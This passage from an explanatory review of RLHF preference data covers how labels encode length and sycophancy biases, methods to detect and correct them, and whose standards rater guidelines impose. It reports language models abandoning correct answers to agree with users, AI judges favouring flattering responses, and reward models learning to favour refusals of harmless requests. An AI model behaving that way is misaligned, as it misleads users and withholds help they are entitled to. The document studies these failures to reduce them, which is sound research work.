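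Min and colleagues also flipped the most suspect labels and retrained the reward models. Flipping 9.84% of the length dataset raised accuracy on pairs with short winners from 49.9% to 64.1%, but lowered it on pairs with long winners from 44.9% to 38.1%. The gain is partly circular because they chose the flips to reduce the loss on the same short-winner pairs. Accuracy across both sets, weighted by size, rose only from about 47% to 49%, still no better than guessing. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Flipping 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic response had won, and lowered it from 74% to 68% where the more sycophantic one had won.

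### Whether to flip, delete or relabel

The researchers then applied the method to the original hh-rlhf labels, with no planted errors. Four people, including two of the researchers, judged the 100 labels most suspected of length bias and 100 random ones without seeing the original choices. They disagreed with 47 of the suspect labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 ties. They disagreed with only 13 of the random labels. In one suspect pair, where a user was locked out of a car, the rater had chosen a response that recommended a car-sharing app for a jump-start over one that suggested calling roadside assistance.

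If these judgements are correct, a developer has the following options for the 100 suspect labels.

| Treatment | Right labels | Wrong labels | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 38 | 47 | 15 |
| Flip them all | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Delete them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Have people relabel them | 85 | 0 | 15 |

Flipping all 85 labels corrects 47 and breaks 38, a net gain of only nine. Even that gain is uncertain, because 47 out of 85 is too close to half for a sample of this size to show that most suspect labels are wrong. The 38 broken labels could also do more harm than random errors, because if most of them correctly favoured a longer response, flipping them would bias the reward model towards short responses. Deleting all 85 loses the 38 correct labels but adds no false ones, so it is safer if nobody can check the labels.

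Relabelling is better still, and the filter greatly reduces the number of labels to check. A developer checking labels at random would have to read about 360 to find 47 mistakes. Flipping also gets riskier further down the list, where labels are less likely to be wrong. Flipping the 100 random labels would correct 13 and make 69 wrong.

For sycophancy, the judges disagreed with 55 of the 100 most suspect labels and agreed with 36, and nine were ties. In the random sample for this test, they disagreed with 33, so the filter helped less than it did for length.

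A sycophancy filter can easily remove good labels, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. To avoid removing those labels, a developer needs to validate the filter on pairs where the user is right as well as pairs where the user is wrong.

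### Using suspect labels to improve guidelines

Suspect labels can also show which habit a rater needs to change. Min and colleagues tested this with two simulated raters, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. Both saw the same scores for each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted them differently. The scores came from real people who had rated the responses for HelpSteer2. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she marked responses down for verbosity. Bob had five alternative sets of weights, including 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3.

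Suppose two responses differ only in that one scores two points higher on correctness and two points lower on verbosity. Alice puts the more correct response ahead by 2.74, while Bob, with the weights above, puts the wordier one ahead by 3.8.

Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice about 430. The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and calculated how each label affected the loss on Alice's labels. They treated the more harmful half of Bob's labels as mistakes, then used a standard classification method to find the weights that best separated the two halves, and gave Bob these new weights. Bob and Alice had agreed on 73% of labels, and the new weights improved this by 15.8%. The reward model's accuracy improved by only 2.2%.

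With real raters, a developer could look for what the harmful labels have in common and address it in the guidelines, for example by adding worked examples in which the padded answer is rated lower. But this experiment did not retrain any human raters. Bob was a formula that adopted its new weights exactly and judged correctness as well as Alice did. People may misjudge correctness, and if told to stop rewarding length, they may ignore the advice or start penalising useful detail.

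### Finding biases that nobody has named

Influence functions can only test for a bias that the validation set represents. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding possible biases in a preference dataset without specifying them in advance. The method converts the two responses in each pair into numerical representations of their meaning and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model names each feature after seeing five strong examples, and another language model checks the name on 300 other pairs.

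The last step is a logistic regression like the one Sharma and colleagues used, but it includes the difference in length between the two responses, so it identifies features that predict which response wins after accounting for length.

In data from LMArena, a public website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In many pairs where only one response refused, the request was harmful and refusing was correct. Movva and colleagues flipped the 1,000 labels where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and instruction-following, did not change significantly. Those scores don't measure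 whether the model had also started to favour refusals of harmless requests, as happened in the project by Mu and colleagues.

A feature can predict raters' choices without being a bias. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Flipping those labels would have rewarded responses for going off topic. The labels could still train a reward model to penalize the subject where it is relevant, so a better remedy would be to add pairs in which mentioning it improves the response.

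The method can also miss important biases. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because the method's numerical representations are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. The search is therefore unlikely to find a preference for confident falsehoods. On hh-rlhf, the features improved on guessing only 30% as much as a trained reward model did.

### Adding pairs that contradict the bias

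A developer can also keep the existing labels and add new pairs in which the biased response is labeled as worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

They first measured the biases by having GPT-4o rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. A second rewrite removed the feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people then compared 100 pairs of versions for each feature. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. People seem to dislike extra length when it adds little information, even though the reward models trained on human preferences favour it.

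For sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models chose the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but three AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. An AI judge is therefore a risky choice for relabelling pairs that a sycophancy filter has flagged.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and added it to the losing response. They kept the original winner, so the model is trained on pairs where the response with the feature loses. They trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 examples for each bias, most or all of which were these new pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

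| Feature | How often the models prefer the exaggerated version | How often the models disagree with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. General quality, measured by average RewardBench scores, hardly changed when the researchers treated one bias at a time, and fell by only about 0.9% when they treated length, jargon and vagueness together.

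The sycophancy result is hard to interpret because the measure treats the majority's choice as correct. If people favour agreeable responses too often, a model that becomes less sycophantic than they are will score worse.

### Changing how much each pair counts

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep every pair and its label but change each pair's weight in training. They use a measure closely related to influence functions to estimate how each pair affects a reward model's loss on two parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In one part, the better response is plainer or shorter than the worse one; in the other, it is longer or has more formatting. They then retrain a 9-billion-parameter model with weights calculated to improve it on the first part and make it worse on the second.

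| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Style favours the worse response | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both responses have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Style favours the better response | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model relied much less on style, but it didn't get better at judging content. Its gain where style was misleading almost exactly matched its loss where style was helpful. This may still be a good trade for RLHF, because training pushes the policy toward whatever style the reward model overrates.

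The new weights also made the model much worse at recognising good answers to sensitive but acceptable requests. The researchers traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with another experiment. A developer who deletes or flips labels can look for side effects in the same way.

### Sycophancy that no single label reveals

All these methods assume that a developer can find or create pairs that show the bias. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, only pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one can change the relative reward for agreement. The theory assumes that each response's score can vary independently, but a real model generalises from one kind of pair to another, so other pairs may also matter when a developer is looking for sycophancy.

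Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often an open language model, OLMo 3, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the roughly 260,000 training pairs contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. In about half of the pairs, the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller and far less sycophantic model. Training on only those pairs gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

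Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect, which suggests that many pairs that did not look suspect each carried a small part of the signal. These labels did not come from human raters, but human labels could have a similar effect if raters usually prefer the responses of a more capable model and that model is also more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found that the ratio of the two source models' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate well. Changing the models that write the responses may therefore work better than searching for bad labels.

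Sycophancy can begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested several open models after each stage of training and found that much of their sycophancy was already present before preference training, which often had little or no further effect. The effect of DPO also differs between models. Blank and colleagues found that another open model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic at that stage. Before paying to clean preference labels, a developer should measure sycophancy before and after preference training to see whether the labels are the main cause.

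## Whose standard guidelines and filters impose

A developer who tells raters to penalise length, or flips labels that look sycophantic, has decided which response should have won. That is easy to defend when the losing response contains a false sum, as in the shopkeeper example, but many pairs contain no error. One group of raters may find a joke harmless while another finds it insulting. If the developer removes one group's choice as bias, they replace a view that people hold for good reasons with their own judgement. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

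Leaving the labels unfiltered doesn't let the public decide either. Anthropic did little filtering in its 2022 project, and about 20 crowd workers produced most of its data. Even a representative pool would not protect minority views, because training can exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one of two kinds of response and the starting model produces each kind half the time. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between them is then 0.41. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 1, the optimal policy produces the majority's kind 60% of the time, which matches the public. At a strength of 0.1, it does so 98% of the time.

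### Three roles for raters

Whether it is wrong to overrule raters depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. One is the extension model, in which raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response. A good rater gives the answer the designers would have given, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

Under the evidence model, raters know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a statement about chemistry is true, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people find a word offensive.

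Under the authority model, the labels count because of who gave them. A random or representative group of raters acts as a "mini-legislature" with authority that no rater has alone, and the developer has agreed to accept the group's decisions even when it thinks they are mistaken.

The table shows which tools suit each role. It follows Coyne's recommendations, but parts of the guidelines column are inferences from the rest of the argument, because Coyne discusses guidelines mainly in terms of how to word the question.

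| Role of raters | Detailed guidelines | Gold labels | Removing raters who disagree | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Yes | Yes, from the designers | Yes | Usually fine |
| Give evidence about facts | Yes, on how to check | Only if the answers are known to be true | Yes, if most raters are competent | Usually fine |
| Give evidence about community views | No, beyond a clear question | No | No | No, keep the percentages |
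| Decide with authority | Only on the procedure | No | No | Depends on what is fair |

Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines on hate speech raised agreement among raters from about 73% to 94%. That is a good result for a company that wants raters to apply its policy, but one that wants to know what people consider hateful would have lost most of the information it was paying for.

The case for deciding facts by majority vote rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, adding raters makes the majority more reliable if they err independently and each is right more than half the time, but less reliable if each is right less than half the time. If each rater is right 40% of the time, as might happen with a common misconception, a majority vote of 25 raters is right only about 15% of the time.

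Under the authority model, a majority vote is a natural default because people who lose one vote can accept the result, since they may win the next. This argument is much weaker for a group that loses every time, and Coyne notes that developers may then need to weight votes by group.

### Projects that mix the roles

Coyne argues that some projects combine roles that undermine each other. Extension and authority are incompatible, because a panel has no independence if a company picks members who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they differ. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers only want to get the facts or the community's view right. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury.

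OpenAI's InstructGPT project mostly treated raters as extensions of its researchers, but it also chose them partly for their own knowledge of sensitive speech. Anthropic wanted its raters to judge independently, but may have made their judgement less independent by discussing hard cases with them. Coyne calls such inconsistencies minor, and OpenAI's approach may not be inconsistent at all, because a company can sensibly want raters who recognise slurs that its researchers would miss and still want them to apply its policy.

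A more serious problem arises when a company describes its process inaccurately. If it tells the public that representative people shaped the model, but removes the ones who disagree with its gold labels, it appears to have shared responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control. Coyne also suspects that minority preferences disappear because developers ask for the public's views, then use filters and votes to discard dissent as noise.

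### What raters disagree about

How much a filter suppresses depends on what the disagreements are about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined every rater's label in two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs with three to five raters each). On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters picked different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference.

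The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 of these disagreements in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. The table leaves out two causes that accounted for 5% or less.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
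| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

With samples this small, any of these figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Still, length is the most common cause in both datasets. Raters may prefer longer answers on average, but many individuals prefer shorter ones, so any single rule about length will overrule some raters.

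That is not much of an injustice, because most of these disputes concern style. Coyne thinks a company is largely entitled to decide how its own product talks. The objection about minority views is stronger for disagreements over safety and refusals, such as whether a chatbot should discuss acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. These disagreements were common only in MultiPref, which took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

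### What reward models do with split votes

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every rater's label, and tested whether a small score gap indicated a split vote. The detection scores, where 0.5 is chance, were 0.46 and 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. The score gaps were about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

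Using every label didn't help, which is surprising because an even split should pull the gap towards zero. This may be because pairs that divide people often contain two very different responses, such as a long one and a short one, and the model applies what it learned about length from all the other pairs.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of opinion as well as an average. Each response gets a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the difference between two responses follows

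$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people's tendency to score similar responses alike. A difference above 1.5 counts as a clear preference for A, and one below −1.5 as a clear preference for B.

Suppose response A scores 0.5 higher than response B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, about 2% of people clearly prefer A and almost nobody clearly prefers B. With a standard deviation of 2, 31% clearly prefer A and 16% clearly prefer B. A model that outputs only one score per response can't distinguish these cases.

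The new model chose the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary reward model and raised the detection score to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are too low to identify individual split pairs reliably, but using such a model costs much less than hiring several raters for every pair.

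Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers remove the split pairs or handle them separately. Removal stops the majority from deciding those pairs, but it is also a filter, and it discards both sides' ratings. NVIDIA had already left samples with high disagreement out of its original release of HelpSteer2, so the released data showed less disagreement than the raters had expressed.

The developer could instead set a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever any rater thinks the model should, but evaluation can then penalise the model for following that policy. Zhang and colleagues read the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. On 21 of them, the responses differed in whether they refused, and the judge always preferred the one that complied. If a developer uses such a benchmark to choose its models, the judge's standard can override the one in the guidelines.

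### Keeping dissent with a jury

A developer may know that 40% of people object to a response but not who they are, which sometimes matters more. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, therefore model each rater separately. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, race and politics.

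The system learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment from its text, the rater's past ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching raters at random, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result and how often the juries disagreed.

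For example, suppose that 20% of raters belong to a group that a comment mocks. In that group, 80% call the comment toxic, compared with 40% of everyone else. Across all raters, 48% call it toxic, so a majority vote labels it non-toxic. If the group has half the seats on a jury, the expected share is 60%, and the comment is labeled toxic.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset's implicit juries. Using them changed 14% of the system's classifications. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

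The 14% shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better. The jurors are also simulated, so an error in predicting a whole group would affect every jury that includes it. Gordon and colleagues tested toxicity ratings, not RLHF. A developer could in principle use a jury's average predicted score as the reward, but would need to know who gave each label, which many preference datasets don't record.

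Coyne classes jury learning under the authority model. That seems only partly right, because the moderators chose the jury's composition themselves. A moderator who keeps adjusting the jury until it gives the verdicts they want has returned to the extension model. The method's advantage is that the jury's composition is on record, so other people can challenge it.

### Disagreement that representation cannot fix

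A seat on a jury helps only raters who have a view to represent. Responding to the literature on representing diverse preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings may not be preferences, and the inconsistent scores they found for identical responses give this some support. They also cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Giving more weight to labels from raters who have no opinion only adds noise.

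Other raters have real opinions but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If older raters favour the first reading and younger raters the second, their labels will differ consistently, and a developer could mistake this for a clash of values and train a separate reward model for each group. The groups might agree if they were told which kind of help was meant.

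This reply also weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements come from personal preferences and few from mistakes. They inferred the causes by reading pairs that people had already labelled, and that data can't distinguish a rater who prefers short answers from one who chose the short answer on a whim. To tell them apart, a developer would have to show raters similar pairs again. About a fifth of the disagreements they classified also involved an ambiguous prompt. In those cases, a model that asks the user what they meant may work better than any way of counting votes.

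But the reply doesn't justify deleting unstable labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on. Random answers can't easily explain a difference between groups that persists when the developer repeats and rewords the question. If interviews also show that both groups understand the question the same way, the developer has found a real disagreement.

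### Political topics in rating guidelines

Designers' standards can also change, sometimes on subjects that bitterly divide the public. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* summarises Politico's account of two sets of instructions for people who rate the output of Apple's AI models. About 200 people in Barcelona do this work for a contractor, Transperfect. They used one document from 2024 until early 2025, and Apple issued the other in March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office.

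According to Politico, the new document dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and several other disputed territories to a list of sensitive topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also gave raters more detail on handling questions about Trump, but didn't change how the model should behave on that subject.

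Apple said that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updates its topics to improve its models. Transperfect's co-chief executive also denied the claims and said that none of the more than 70 updates over the past year had changed any policy. 9to5Mac points out that Apple did not deny the specific edits. The report of the edits and Apple's denial could both be true if Apple regards the edits as routine. Apple also described the contractors' work as evaluation, so it is unclear whether the ratings trained a model. There is no public measurement of how the edits changed the ratings.

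A second case is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell reports a Business Insider finding that xAI told its human "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The instructions also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. To follow that last instruction, raters must decide which debates have merit on both sides, and a list of faults to look for on one side will influence their decisions. Snoswell does not report any change to these instructions or any reply from xAI about them.

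Customers may also add pressure. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that the US government buys. A supplier could reasonably write both into its rating guidelines, but would still have to decide what counts as neutral.

Ordinary quality checks would not reveal a political change of this kind, because if a company rewrites its guidelines and gold labels together, raters can agree with each other and with the gold labels as often as before. Under the extension model, this is how the system should work, and the company is responsible for the result, but outsiders can hold it responsible only if they can read the guidelines.

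### One factual question and one contested question

Coyne proposes that developers separate the qualities that can be judged separately and choose the raters, instructions, checks and voting rule for each, instead of using one process for all of them. The designers could settle matters of style, but a survey of the community would be better for judging offensiveness.

Suppose a user asks a factual question, such as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One response gives the right figure curtly, and the other gives a dangerous figure in a warm, reassuring tone. Even if 70% of untrained raters prefer the warm response, their preference is no reason to reward it. The developer should hire pharmacists, tell them to check a reference work, test them on doses already confirmed there, and remove those who often get them wrong. Guidelines and filters are entirely appropriate for a factual question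 like this, and the objection about minority views does not apply.

Coyne's example of a contested question is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this question to the authority model, even though who won is a matter of fact, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The developer would convene a representative panel, ask what the system should be allowed to do, and keep dissenting members. It would need to agree on a voting rule beforehand.

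The proposal works best here if the developer divides the question again. The panel can decide whether the model answers, but fact-checkers should judge what the answer says, because no vote can change the fact that Joe Biden won. The two standards can still conflict, since users who ask a factual question won't get the true answer if the panel votes for refusal. Coyne leaves open how to weigh conflicting qualities, and suggests asking which of the three models should settle that question too.

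Somebody also has to decide which questions are factual and which are contested, and sorting them by topic is too coarse. Vaccines, for example, are reportedly on Apple's list of sensitive topics. People who know the evidence can judge whether a vaccine causes a particular disease, but whether a government should make it compulsory is a political choice. A company may train its model to hedge about medical facts if it treats the whole topic as contested, or present its own political views as expertise if it treats the whole topic as factual.
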